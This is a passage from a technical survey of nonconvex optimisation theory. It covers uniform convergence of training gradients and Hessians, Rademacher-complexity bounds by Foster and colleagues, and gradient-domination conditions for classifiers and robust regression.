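The proof is easiest to follow with one parameter. The points where the population slope is between −ε and ε form separate intervals. In an interval around a minimum, the population slope rises from −ε to ε at a rate of at least η. The training slope differs from the population slope by at most ε/2, so it is negative at the left end and positive at the right end, and it crosses zero in between. The training slope also rises at a rate of at least η/2 throughout the interval, so it crosses zero only once.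 Outside the intervals, the training slope is at least ε/2 in absolute value, so it is never zero.

With many parameters, the region where the population gradient norm is below ε splits into connected pieces, each containing at most one stationary point. If a piece had two, the squared gradient norm would be zero at both and positive between them, so the lowest route from one to the other would cross a pass where the gradient of the squared norm, 2∇²R∇R, is zero but ∇R is not. The Hessian would then have a zero eigenvalue there, which the assumption excludes.

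The proof uses a theorem from topology to count the stationary points of the training loss in each piece. Each stationary point counts as +1 or −1, according to the sign of the determinant of its Hessian, and the total depends only on the gradient along the edge of the piece. At the edge, the population gradient has norm ε and the empirical gradient is within ε/2 of it, so one can be deformed into the other without ever becoming zero, and the totals are equal. Within a piece, the Hessians of both functions all have the same number of negative eigenvalues, so every point counts with the same sign and none cancel. The training loss therefore has exactly one stationary point in each piece where the population risk has one, and none in pieces where the population risk has none.

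The distance bound comes from the curvature. At a displacement v from a population stationary point, the population gradient norm is at least η‖v‖ − L‖v‖²/2. At the matching stationary point of the training loss, the population gradient norm is at most s. If ‖v‖ ≤ η/L, the lower bound is at least η‖v‖/2, so ‖v‖ ≤ 2s/η. The extra condition on n rules out ‖v‖ > η/L.

*Characterization of Excess Risk for Locally Strongly Convex Population Risk* (2020) proves that, with high probability, the training loss has a local minimum close to each local minimum of the population risk. To draw conclusions about what an optimiser finds, the paper must also assume that the training loss has no extra minima, which Theorem 2 proves.

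### Flat directions at saddles

The strong Morse condition fails in many problems where the population risk is otherwise easy to optimise. One is phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal x\* from the squares of random linear measurements. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) computes the Hessian of its population risk. The saddles form a sphere of radius ‖x\*‖/√3 perpendicular to x\*. For a signal with 100 entries, the Hessian at each saddle has one eigenvalue of 4‖x\*‖², one of −4‖x\*‖² and 98 equal to zero, because the risk is constant along the sphere.

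Li and colleagues allow zero eigenvalues at points that also have a clearly negative one. They require that, wherever the population gradient is small, the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian is either at least η or at most −η. If the training and population gradients also differ by at most ε/2, and the Hessians by at most η/2, the local minima match one to one. The saddles need not match, but any saddles of the training loss near those of the population risk are strict, meaning that they have a direction of downward curvature along which an optimiser can escape. The cubic example fails even this weaker condition, since its only eigenvalue at the origin is zero.

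Minima with flat directions need a different approach. In matrix sensing, we recover a low-rank matrix from random linear measurements by writing it as UUᵀ. Replacing U with UR for any rotation R leaves the product unchanged, so the minima form continuous families and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at each is zero. Li and colleagues treat all these rotated versions of U as a single point and prove the correspondence between stationary points of the training loss and the population risk on the resulting curved space.

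### Classification, robust regression and clustering

To use these results, someone has to analyse the population risk of a particular model. Mei and colleagues did this for three models, each with a number of parameters proportional to the number of features d.

For the classifier with squared loss (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))², they assume that the labels follow the model with true parameters θ₀, so that y = 1 with probability σ(⟨θ₀, x⟩). They also assume that σ always increases and that the features vary in every direction. Write a = ⟨θ, x⟩ and a₀ = ⟨θ₀, x⟩. Averaging over the labels gives

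⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ₀⟩ = 2 E[(σ(a) − σ(a₀)) σ′(a) (a − a₀)]

Since σ is increasing, σ(a) − σ(a₀) and a − a₀ have the same sign, so the expectation is positive unless θ = θ₀. At every other θ, the population gradient therefore has a component pointing away from θ₀, which makes θ₀ the only stationary point even though the risk is nonconvex.

Uniform convergence of the gradient preserves this outward component except in a small neighbourhood of θ₀, where it is too small to outweigh the gap between the training and population gradients. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) uses the same argument and finds a radius of order √(d/n) for the neighbourhood, up to a logarithmic factor. Inside the neighbourhood the population Hessian is positive definite, and by Hessian convergence so is the training Hessian, so the training loss has at most one minimum there.

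Theorem 4 of Mei and colleagues combines these steps. If n is at least a constant times d log d and ‖θ₀‖ ≤ r/3, then with high probability the training loss has one local minimiser in the ball, which is also the global one. It lies within a constant times √(d log n / n) of θ₀. Gradient descent with a small fixed step size converges to it from any starting point within 2r/3 of θ₀. After k steps, the distance to the minimiser is at most a constant times ρᵏ, where ρ < 1 does not depend on n or d, so reducing the error tenfold takes a fixed number of extra steps.

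The constants depend on the radius r. With the logistic σ and a single feature equal to 1 or −1, the population gradient at θ = −10 is below 0.0001, so the uniform gap between the training and population gradients must be even smaller to rule out a stationary point of the training loss there. In the simulations, runs that failed to reach the common minimum often ended on the boundary of the ball.

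For those simulations they generated 100 data sets for each combination of n and d and ran gradient descent on each from ten random starting points. The share of data sets on which all ten runs agreed rose quickly from 0 to 1 as n passed roughly d log d. The runs also agreed on a credit-scoring data set with 690 entries and 14 attributes.

The same conclusions hold for robust regression with the loss ρ(y − ⟨θ, x⟩) and errors in y that are symmetric around zero. Instead of requiring σ to be increasing, we require the average of ρ′(z + error) to be positive for every z > 0. This holds, for example, if the errors have a positive density that decreases away from zero. Without this condition, the population risk can be lower at a wrong parameter than at the true one, and more data does not help. Suppose ρ is constant beyond 4.7, there is one feature equal to 1 or −1, and every error is exactly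 10 or −10. At the true parameter, every residual falls in the flat part and the loss is at its maximum, but a parameter that is wrong by 10 fits half of the samples perfectly.

The third model is a mixture of two equally likely Gaussian clusters. The population risk has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the centres, and a saddle where both estimated centres sit at the midpoint. Xu, Hsu and Maleki proved in 2016 that the population risk has no other stationary points. When n is at least a constant times d log d, the training loss has exactly two local minima in a ball around the saddle, each within a constant times √(d log n / n) of the corresponding population minimum. The convergence guarantee covers a trust-region method, which repeatedly minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss within a small radius and can therefore use negative curvature to leave the saddle.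 In the simulations, plain gradient descent also reached only these two minima.

Two more recent papers examine whether the factor log d is necessary. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, study Gaussian features with n proportional to d. They bound the expected number of local minima with the Kac-Rice formula, which adds up, over all parameter values, how likely the gradient is to vanish there. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, apply the formula to nonconvex losses. They give a condition under which the expected number of local minima does not grow exponentially with the dimension and all minimisers of the training loss share the same asymptotic properties. If the population risk has a unique minimiser, this condition typically holds once n/d exceeds a constant, without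 the logarithm. They expect the minimiser of the training loss to be unique in this regime, but their theorem does not prove it.

### When only the loss values are close

The smoothing algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs only the values of the training loss to be within some ν of the population risk. The training loss may therefore have kinks, and the algorithm never computes its gradient. At each step it draws random displacements z from a normal distribution with standard deviation w in each coordinate and averages

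z [R̂(θ + z) − R̂(θ)] / w²

The expected value of this expression is exactly the gradient of the smoothed training loss. The algorithm steps in the direction opposite to this estimate and adds a little random noise, which pushes it off saddle points.

Averaging over a larger width w removes more of the ripples but also blurs the population risk. The Hessian of the smoothed loss differs from the population Hessian by at most a constant times L√p·w + ν/w². Second-order stationarity allows an error of about √(Lε), so the first term requires w to be at most √(ε/(Lp)). At that width, the second term requires ν to be at most about √(ε³/L)/p, which is the tolerance in their theorem.

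If the algorithm can instead use gradients close to the population gradient, it can average them directly, and the tolerance improves to ε/√p. If the Hessians are also close, Weyl's inequality applies and no smoothing is needed. The table compares the three cases, omitting constant factors.

| What is close | Method | Largest gap allowed | Value for p = 1,000, ε = 0.01, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss values | SGD on smoothed loss values | √(ε³/L)/p | 0.000001 |
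| Gradients | SGD on averaged gradients | ε/√p | 0.0003 |
| Gradients and Hessians | Any that finds a second-order stationary point of the training loss | ε and √(Lε) | 0.01 and 0.1 |

If loss values converge at the rate √(p/n), a value gap of 0.000001 takes about 10¹⁵ samples. The 2016 bound, with its constants set to one, reaches a gradient gap of 0.01 with about 190 million samples, but it requires the loss to be smooth on every sample.

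Jin and colleagues prove that no method with a polynomial number of evaluations can avoid the dependence on p in the first row. They hide a random direction in the population risk. Near the origin, this risk is ‖θ‖² plus a term that makes it curve downward along the hidden direction, so the origin is a saddle. The training loss is just ‖θ‖² within a band around the plane perpendicular to that direction, where the extra term is only of order 1/p, up to logarithms. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball lies in such a band. For p = 1,000, a fixed point falls outside it with probability below one in ten billion. Evaluations inside the band give no information about the direction, so an optimiser settles at the origin, which is a clear minimum of the training loss but a clear saddle of the population risk.

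An algorithm that makes exponentially many evaluations can tolerate a larger value gap, up to order √(ε³/L), which is 0.001 in the example and does not depend on p. No algorithm can succeed when the gap is beyond that order, because the training loss may then contain no information about the hidden direction.

Jin and colleagues apply their method to a single ReLU unit with normally distributed features, a model that the 2016 theorem excludes. The training loss has a crease along the plane perpendicular to each sample, while the population risk is smooth everywhere except at the origin. The true weights are the only second-order stationary point of the population risk within a region where a random starting point lands with at least constant probability. The algorithm comes within distance ε of the true weights if n is at least of order p⁴/ε³, up to logarithms. For a distance of 0.1, about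 ten million samples are enough with ten parameters, and about 10¹⁵ with a thousand.

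## 2018: bounds set by norms instead of the number of parameters

The 2016 bound depends on the number of parameters p because its proof uses a grid whose size is exponential in p for every loss. In 2018, Foster and colleagues replaced the grid with a tool from classical learning theory. For the classifier and for robust regression, their bound on the uniform gradient gap depends on the length of the feature vectors and the radius of the ball that contains θ instead of p, so the model may have more parameters than samples, or even infinitely many.

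### Correlation with random signs

The tool is Rademacher complexity. Toss a fair coin for each of the n samples, and let ξₜ be 1 or −1 accordingly. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions on these samples is

E max over f of [ξ₁f(x₁) + … + ξₙf(xₙ)]

Rademacher complexity measures how well some function in a set can match random signs. A single function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A set that can produce every pattern of 1s and −1s on n examples has complexity n.

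Linear functions ⟨θ, x⟩ with ‖θ‖ ≤ r lie in between. The signed sum of such a function's values is the inner product of θ with the random vector ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ, and its largest value over the ball is r times the length of that vector. This maximum is exact, so no grid over θ is needed. The expected squared length of the random vector is ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖², because ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero when i ≠ j. If no feature vector is longer than b, the complexity is at most rb√n in any dimension. With r = b = 1 and 10,000 samples, this bound is 100, compared with a complexity of 10,000 for a set that matches every pattern.

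Gradients are vectors, so Foster and colleagues take the norm of the signed sum:

E max over θ of ‖ξ₁∇ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ξₙ∇ℓ(θ; zₙ)‖

Symmetrisation connects this quantity to the uniform gradient gap. It uses a second, independent training sample. The population gradient is the expected value of that sample's empirical gradient, so the expected uniform gap is at most the expected largest difference between the two empirical gradients. Swapping the t-th points of the two samples flips the sign of the t-th difference but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so multiplying that difference by ξₜ does not change the expectation. The triangle inequality then separates the two samples. Each contributes the expected complexity divided by n, so the expected uniform gap is at most 2/n times the expected complexity.

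Replacing one sample changes the uniform gap by at most 2G/n, where G is the largest per-sample gradient norm. McDiarmid's inequality, which covers functions that depend only a little on each sample, then bounds the gap by its expected value plus a term of order G√(log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Contraction and the chain rule

The classifier passes its linear predictor through nonlinear functions. For functions with one output, a classical contraction inequality handles this step: applying a function with slope at most L multiplies the complexity by at most L. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, extended it to functions f with K outputs. If each hₜ turns the K outputs into one number, and that number changes by at most L times the distance moved, then

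E max Σₜ ξₜ hₜ(f(xₜ)) ≤ √2 L · E max Σₜ Σₖ ξₜₖ fₖ(xₜ)

The right-hand side, which Foster and colleagues call the vector-valued Rademacher complexity, has a separate random sign for every output of every sample. Maurer disproved the version that uses a single sign per sample and a norm. For a counterexample, let f(xₜ) be either eₜ or −eₜ, chosen freely for each sample, where e₁, …, eₙ are perpendicular unit vectors. The signed sum of the f(xₜ) always has length √n. Let h(v) be the length of v after setting its negative entries to zero, so that h(eₜ) = 1 and h(−eₜ) = 0. Choosing f(xₜ) = eₜ exactly when ξₜ = 1 makes the sum of ξₜh(f(xₜ)) about n/2. With 10,000 samples the two quantities are 100 and about 5,000, and their ratio grows with n, so no constant multiple of the first can bound the second at every n.

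The chain rule of Foster and colleagues (their Theorem 1) applies to a loss of the form Gₜ(Fₜ(θ)), where Fₜ computes K intermediate numbers from the parameters and Gₜ turns them into the loss on sample t. Let Jₜ(θ) be the matrix whose K columns are the gradients of the intermediate numbers. Suppose that ∇Gₜ has norm at most L_G and that Jₜ has Frobenius norm at most L_F. Then

½ E max ‖Σₜ ξₜ ∇Gₜ(Fₜ(θ))‖ ≤ L_F · E max Σₜ ⟨ξₜ, ∇Gₜ(Fₜ(θ))⟩ + L_G · E max ‖Σₜ Jₜ(θ) ξₜ‖

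On the left, the gradient is with respect to θ and ξₜ is a single sign. On the right, ∇Gₜ is the gradient with respect to the K intermediate numbers, and ξₜ is a vector of K signs.

For the proof, we can write the norm on the left as a maximum over unit vectors v. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in direction v is the inner product of ∇Gₜ and the vector of slopes of the K intermediate numbers in direction v. When the first vector changes, the inner product changes by at most L_F times the distance between the old and new vectors. When the second changes, the factor is L_G. Applying Maurer's inequality to the two vectors together gives the two terms.

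### The classifier, line by line

The loss (σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − y)² has one intermediate number, Fₜ(θ) = ⟨θ, xₜ⟩, and Gₜ(a) = (σ(a) − yₜ)². Suppose σ′ and σ″ are at most A in absolute value, with A ≥ 1.

1. The gradient on sample t is Gₜ′(⟨θ, xₜ⟩) xₜ, a number times the feature vector, where Gₜ′(a) = 2(σ(a) − yₜ)σ′(a).
2. Since σ and y both lie between 0 and 1, |Gₜ′| ≤ 2A, so L_G = 2A. The gradient of ⟨θ, xₜ⟩ is xₜ, so L_F = b.
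3. By the chain rule, the complexity of the gradients is at most 2b · E max Σₜ ξₜ Gₜ′(⟨θ, xₜ⟩) + 4A · E‖Σₜ ξₜxₜ‖.
4. The second derivative Gₜ″ = 2σ′² + 2(σ − yₜ)σ″ is at most 4A². By the one-output contraction inequality, the first expectation is therefore at most 4A² times the complexity of the linear functions, which is r · E‖Σₜ ξₜxₜ‖.
5. Both terms now contain the same random sum of feature vectors, whose expected length is at most b√n. The total is at most (8A²rb² + 4Ab)√n.

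Multiplying by 2/n gives an expected uniform gradient gap of at most (16A²rb² + 8Ab)/√n, which does not contain p. For the logistic function, |Gₜ′| is at most 0.5 and |Gₜ″| is at most 0.32, and the same steps give (1.28rb² + 2b)/√n. With feature vectors of length 1, weights of length up to 10 and a million samples, the expected gap is at most 0.015 for any number of parameters.

The same argument covers robust regression, with Gₜ(a) = ρ(a − yₜ), if ρ′ and ρ″ are bounded. It also works with other norms. If every entry of x is at most b in absolute value and ‖θ‖₁ ≤ r, the largest entry of the gradient gap is of order rb²√(log p/n) for fixed A. Even with a million parameters, √(log p) is only about 3.7. Multiplying this bound by ‖θ − θ₀‖₁ gives a bound of the same form as the one in the 2016 theorem for sparse parameters.

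The radius now matters much more than it did in 2016, when it entered directly only through a logarithm. Here, allowing weights ten times as long makes the main term ten times as large. Foster and colleagues limit the cost by applying the bound to a series of ever larger balls, as one can with the 2016 theorem. For every θ with length between 1 and some r_max, the gap is then at most of order

‖θ‖ A²b²/√n + Ab √(log(log(r_max)/δ)/n)

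so the length of the trained θ replaces the largest length allowed. Adding a penalty λ‖θ‖²/2 to the training loss also limits that length. At a stationary point the gradient of the penalty, λθ, must cancel ∇R̂(θ), so ‖θ‖ ≤ G/λ. For the logistic classifier with b = 1 and λ = 0.001, that is at most 500.

### Constant variance per entry or a bounded norm

The rates √(p/n) and 1/√n often refer to gradients of different sizes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. At a fixed θ, the gap is about √(p/n) if each of the p entries of the per-sample gradient has variance 1, but at most about 1/√n, whatever p is, if the whole gradient has norm at most 1.

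The 2016 theorem uses the first convention, since it allows noise of size τ in every direction. *Some compact notations for concentration inequalities and user-friendly results* (2019) uses it too, for losses of the form ℓ(⟨θ, x⟩) with sub-Gaussian features. It bounds the uniform gap by a multiple of √(p log(n/p)/n). With 1,000 parameters and a million samples, log(n/p) is 6.9, half the log n in the 2016 bound.

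Neither the 2016 bound nor the 2018 bound is always better for the classifier. The table uses p = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and r = 1, and omits logarithms and constant factors.

| Feature vectors | Gap at one fixed θ | 2016 bound | 2018 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, mostly in a few directions | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 independent entries, each 1 or −1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

In the first row τ is about 1, because nearly all the noise can point the same way, and the 2016 bound is too large by a factor of √p. In the second row τ is also about 1, but the feature vectors have length √p, or about 32. The 2018 bound contains the square of that length and is too large by the same factor. Foster and colleagues write that the two bounds agree when the features have length √p, as standard normal features do. But the bounds agree only if τ is also √p, and for standard normal features τ is a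 constant.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, prove a lower bound of order √(p/n). Their loss is ½‖θ − z‖², where z has p independent entries equal to 0 or 1, each with mean between 1/3 and 2/3. The gradient on one sample is θ − z, so the gap at every θ is the distance between the average of the samples and the mean of z, as in the constant-prediction example. The proof shows that, for large n, each entry of the average differs from its mean by more than half its standard deviation with probability at least 1/10. Because the entries are independent, for large p at least p/20 of them do so with probability at least 1/2. The gap is then at least about 0.05√(p/n). The gap is typically about 0.5√(p/n), or 0.016 in the example with 1,000 parameters.

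Zhou and colleagues use this result to argue that uniform convergence cannot yield the p^(1/4)/√n rate they prove for differentially private gradient descent, RMSProp and Adam. That rate assumes the loss is smooth and every per-sample gradient has norm at most a constant G. The quadratic loss is smooth with constant 1, but its gradients have no such bound. They grow without limit as θ moves away from the samples, and even at the best θ some sample has a gradient of norm at least √p/2, because the all-zeros and all-ones samples are √p apart. Dividing the samples by √p keeps the gradients bounded on any fixed ball, and the gap falls to about 0.5/√n. The lower bound therefore comes from the size of the gradients and would hold even at a single θ chosen in advance.

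### When √p is the price of uniformity

A factor of √p can still appear when every gradient has bounded norm. For loss values, *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016) proves that uniform convergence to within ε can require on the order of p/ε² samples, even when the losses are convex. The construction uses a very large set of parameter values at which the losses vary independently.

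Nonconvex smooth losses allow the same construction for gradients. The unit ball in p dimensions contains at least 2ᵖ points at least 1/2 apart. The loss has a smooth bump of radius 1/4 around each point, and an independent coin toss for each sample and each bump decides whether the bump points up or down. With a smoothness constant of 1, the steepest slope of a bump can be about 0.05. The population risk and its gradient are zero everywhere. At any fixed θ, the gap between the training and population gradients is at most about 0.05/√n. But the largest of 2ᵖ independent averages of coin tosses is about 1.2√(p/n), so the uniform gap is about 0.06√(p/n). With 1,000 parameters and a million samples, the gap is about 0.00005 at a fixed point and 0.0018 at the worst one. This loss meets both assumptions of Zhou and colleagues, so their conclusion about uniform convergence holds despite the flaw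 in their example.

The classifier avoids this problem because its gradient on a sample depends on θ only through ⟨θ, x⟩, and linear functions cannot match random signs well in any dimension. In the bump example, each region of parameter space has its own noise, so smoothness and bounded gradients are not enough by themselves.

Convexity does not make them enough either. *Convex SGD* (2024) shows that, for losses with smoothness constant 1 and gradients of norm at most 2, the gap between population risk and training loss at an optimal solution can stay constant as p grows, however large n is. A loss of this kind also gives a smooth version of the earlier coin-flip example. Each sample z has p independent entries equal to 1 or −1, and the loss is half the sum of max(0, zₖθₖ)² over the entries. With 20 samples and ten million parameters, some entry almost certainly equals −1 in every sample.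 At the θ with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, the empirical gradient is zero and the population gradient has norm 0.5, as in the original example. The dependence on p is much weaker than in the bump example, since the uniform gap over the unit ball grows only like √(log p/n).

### Deeper models

Foster and colleagues work out their chain rule only for models with a single linear predictor. A network with one hidden layer of K smooth units has K intermediate numbers per sample. If the output weights are fixed and the second derivatives of Gₜ stay bounded as K grows, the chain rule still gives a bound that does not depend on the input dimension. However, bounding the K outputs one at a time makes the bound grow like K²rb²/√n, where r now bounds the Frobenius norm of all the hidden weights. With K = 100, r = b = 1 and a million samples, the bound is about 10, which is too large to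 be useful.

Some of the dependence on K may come from the proof technique. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) sharpens Maurer's inequality for functions that change by at most L times the largest change in any single output. It reduces the factor for K outputs from K to √K, up to logarithms, if the complexity of each output is measured on the worst possible data. For clustering with 100 centres, this makes the bound on the loss values about ten times smaller.

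With more layers, the matrix Jₜ(θ) depends on the weights, so the last term of the chain rule is no longer a simple random sum. One can apply the rule again to each layer, but each application multiplies the bound by another factor of 2 and by the norms of further weight matrices. Ten applications multiply the bound by about 1,000, not counting the norms.

Much better bounds exist for the outputs of deep networks. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) bounds their Rademacher complexity, divided by n, by

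b(√(2 log 2 · D) + 1) · M₁M₂⋯M_D / √n

for a network with D layers whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_D. With ten layers of norm 1, inputs of length 1 and a million samples, this is 0.005. With layers of norm 2 it is 4.8. The theorem covers activations such as ReLU, whose slopes jump, so the proof does not transfer directly to gradients.

### Hessians

Foster and colleagues also prove a chain rule for second derivatives. For the classifier, assuming that σ‴ is bounded as well, it gives a uniform Hessian gap of order

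(rb³ + b²√(log p))/√n

in operator norm. The logarithm comes from the random sum of the matrices ξₜxₜxₜᵀ, to which they apply a general inequality for the operator norm. For this model one can remove it. The operator norm is at most the Frobenius norm, and squared Frobenius norms add up in the same way as squared lengths of vectors, so the expected norm of the sum is at most b²√n.

A Hessian bound without p does not extend the one-to-one correspondence between stationary points to models with more parameters than samples. The population Hessian of the classifier is the average of Gₜ″ times xxᵀ, so with the logistic function and features of length 1, the absolute values of its p eigenvalues add up to at most 0.32. With 1,000 parameters, at least one eigenvalue is therefore at most 0.00032 in absolute value. The correspondence requires a Hessian gap of at most half the smallest absolute eigenvalue,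 which takes about 39 million samples if the gap is 1/√n. In general, the number of samples required grows like p². For features spread evenly over all directions, the 2016 theorem needs only on the order of p log p samples, because τ is then about 1/√p and the Hessian bound contains τ².

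## When a small population gradient means a small population risk

The population risk can be high even where its gradient is zero. In the mixture of two Gaussian clusters, for example, the gradient is zero at the saddle where both estimated centres sit at the midpoint. The loss can also be close to its worst possible value on a nearly flat plateau, like the one the classifier has at θ = −4.6. A bound on the gradient gap therefore gives a useful bound on the risk only if the population risk has a suitable shape.

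### Gradient domination

Foster and colleagues use a condition called gradient domination. Let θ₀ minimise the population risk over the set of allowed parameters, and call R(θ) − R(θ₀) the excess risk at θ. The condition holds with exponent α, between 1 and 2, and constant D if, for every θ in the set,

R(θ) − R(θ₀) ≤ D ‖∇R(θ)‖ᵅ

Any point with zero gradient must then have zero excess risk, so the population risk has no saddles or non-global minima. With α = 2 this is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The quadratic ηθ²/2 satisfies it with D = 1/(2η), so D is larger when the quadratic is flatter. The function θ² + 3 sin²θ satisfies it with D = 3. This function is not convex, since it curves downward around θ = π/2, but its only stationary point is zero. With α = 1, every convex function satisfies the condition on a ball of radius r with D = 2r, because its tangent at θ lies below the graph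 and θ₀ is at most 2r away.

If training stops where the empirical gradient norm is at most ε, and the uniform gradient gap is s, the excess risk there is at most D(ε + s)ᵅ. Proposition 1 of Foster and colleagues replaces s with its expected value and a term for unlucky samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output θ̂ of any algorithm has an excess risk of at most a small constant times

D [‖∇R̂(θ̂)‖ᵅ + E max ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ᵅ + (G√(log(1/δ)/n))ᵅ]

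where G is the largest per-sample gradient norm. If the expected gap is of order 1/√n and the optimiser brings the empirical gradient down to the same size, the excess risk is of order D/√n for α = 1 and D/n for α = 2.

Only the population risk has to satisfy gradient domination. Suppose it is θ²/2 and the training loss is θ²/2 + 0.00001 sin(1000θ). The training loss has several local minima near zero, most of which are not global, so it violates gradient domination for every D. But the gradients of the two functions differ by at most 0.01, so each of these minima has |θ| ≤ 0.01 and an excess risk of at most 0.00005.

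Some papers make stronger assumptions. *Generalization Error Bounds with Probabilistic Guarantee for SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) imposes the condition on the training loss, and notes that many nonconvex problems satisfy it only around the global minimisers. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) requires the training loss to satisfy it for every possible training set, with a constant that depends on neither n nor p. SGD then provably approaches the global minimum of the training loss, not just a stationary point.

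### The condition for a classifier

Foster and colleagues derive gradient domination for the classifier with loss (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))². They assume that the labels follow the model with parameters θ₀, that θ and θ₀ have length at most r, and that the slope σ′ lies between c > 0 and C at every possible score ⟨θ, x⟩. The scores under θ and θ₀ are a = ⟨θ, x⟩ and a₀ = ⟨θ₀, x⟩.

1. For every x, the error y − σ(a₀) has mean zero, so the excess risk is E(σ(a) − σ(a₀))².
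2. As before, the inner product ⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ₀⟩ equals 2E[(σ(a) − σ(a₀)) σ′(a) (a − a₀)], and the quantity inside is never negative. Replacing σ′(a) with c can only lower it.
3. Since σ rises at a rate of at most C, |a − a₀| is at least |σ(a) − σ(a₀)|/C. The inner product is therefore at least 2c/C times the excess risk.
4. The inner product is also at most ‖∇R(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ₀‖, which is at most 2r‖∇R(θ)‖.

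Together these steps give

R(θ) − R(θ₀) ≤ (rC/c) ‖∇R(θ)‖

This is gradient domination with α = 1 and D = rC/c, a constant that does not involve p.

The ratio C/c depends heavily on the range of the scores. The logistic function has slope 0.25 at zero, 0.197 at 1 and 0.000045 at 10. So C/c is about 1.3 if all scores lie within 1 of zero, and about 5,500 if they lie within 10. With feature vectors of length 1 and a million samples, the 2018 bound on the expected gap is 0.0033 for r = 1 and 0.015 for r = 10. If training ends at an empirical gradient of zero, the bound on the excess risk is about 0.004 for r = 1 and about 800 for r = 10. The second bound is useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

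A better proof could not remove most of this growth. If the only feature always equals 1, θ₀ = 10 and θ = −10, the excess risk is almost 1 and the gradient norm is 0.00009, so D must be at least 11,000. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that c can be as small as about e^(−rb), where b is the largest feature length, and suggest treating rb as a constant. They also compare their result with GLMtron, a 2011 algorithm by Kakade and colleagues for this type of model. GLMtron leaves the factor σ′(a) out of the gradient, so its steps do not shrink on a plateau and its guarantee needs no lower bound on the slope.

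The same constant holds for robust regression with the loss ρ(y − ⟨θ, x⟩) and symmetric errors. Let z = ⟨θ − θ₀, x⟩, and let h(z) be the average of ρ′(z + error). If ρ″ is at most C, the excess risk is at most (C/2) E z², because the gradient at θ₀ is zero. If h(z) ≥ cz for every positive z that can occur, the inner product of ∇R(θ) and θ − θ₀ is at least c E z². Dividing the first bound by the second gives D = rC/c. Foster and colleagues assume only a lower bound on the slope of h at zero, but the proof requires h(z) ≥ cz over the whole range of positive z. This matters for Tukey's biweight loss, which is constant beyond a cutoff. With a cutoff of 4.7 and no errors, C/c is 1.5 if |z| stays below 2 and 13 if it stays below 4. If |z| can exceed 4.7, no c > 0 works, because ρ′ is zero there.

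### How many samples a stationary point needs

If the features vary in every direction, the classifier also satisfies the condition with α = 2. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. The inner product in step 2 is at least 2c²λ‖θ − θ₀‖², so ‖θ − θ₀‖ is at most ‖∇R(θ)‖/(2c²λ). Replacing 2r with this bound in step 4 gives D = C/(4c³λ). For feature vectors of length 1 spread evenly over p directions, λ = 1/p, so D grows in proportion to p.

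On the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to reach an excess risk of ε in any dimension, and p/ε are enough if λ is at least of order 1/p. With the constants set to one and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 samples for any p, or 2,000 for p = 20. Foster and colleagues show that both rates are optimal up to constants. The rates hold for any method that brings the empirical gradient norm down to order 1/√n. A point with a gradient this small always exists, because the population gradient is zero at θ₀ and the empirical gradient there differs from it by order 1/√n. If θ₀ has only k nonzero entries, a bound of order k log p/n holds under a weaker eigenvalue condition that concerns only nearly sparse directions.

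The rate p/ε understates the dependence on p in high dimensions. For evenly spread features of length 1 and weights of length 1, a typical score is about 1/√p. With p = 1,000 that is 0.03, so the labels are nearly coin flips. For typical scores to be of order 1, the individual entries of the feature vector must be of order 1, rather than its total length. Xu and Zeevi point out that the excess risk bound then grows like p²/n, which is a factor of p more than necessary.

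These guarantees apply only if the optimiser ends inside the ball, which general-purpose methods do not ensure. One remedy is again the penalty λ‖θ‖²/2, where λ now denotes its strength. Suppose ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and the gap at any θ of length L ≥ 1 is at most kL/√n for some constant k. At a stationary point of the penalised loss, the empirical gradient is −λθ. Since the population gradient has no negative component along θ − θ₀,

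λL(L − 1) ≤ (kL/√n)(L + 1)

For λ = 2k/√n this gives L ≤ 3, so the weights stay short. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ of this order, every stationary point of the penalised loss has excess risk of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Letting the gap shrink near the optimum

With their peeling technique, Xu and Zeevi prove a bound on the gradient gap that shrinks near θ₀, which they call uniform localised convergence of gradients. They assume that the change in the per-sample gradient between two parameter values, divided by the distance between them, has sub-exponential tails of scale M. A loss that is smooth with constant M on every sample satisfies this, up to a constant factor. Let g₀ be the gap at θ₀. Apart from logarithms and a correction for distances below 1/n, they prove that with high probability, for all θ simultaneously,

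‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ g₀ + kM √(p/n) ‖θ − θ₀‖

where k is an absolute constant. The number of parameters now multiplies only the distance to θ₀. Since θ₀ does not depend on the sample, g₀ is typically about √(v₀/n), where v₀ is the expected squared norm of the per-sample gradient at θ₀.

The next step uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the population risk. Write its constant as D = 1/(2μ), so that μ measures curvature. The condition implies that the gradient norm is at least μ times the distance to the nearest minimiser. If θ₀ is the only one,

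μ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖∇R(θ)‖ ≤ ‖∇R̂(θ)‖ + g₀ + kM √(p/n) ‖θ − θ₀‖

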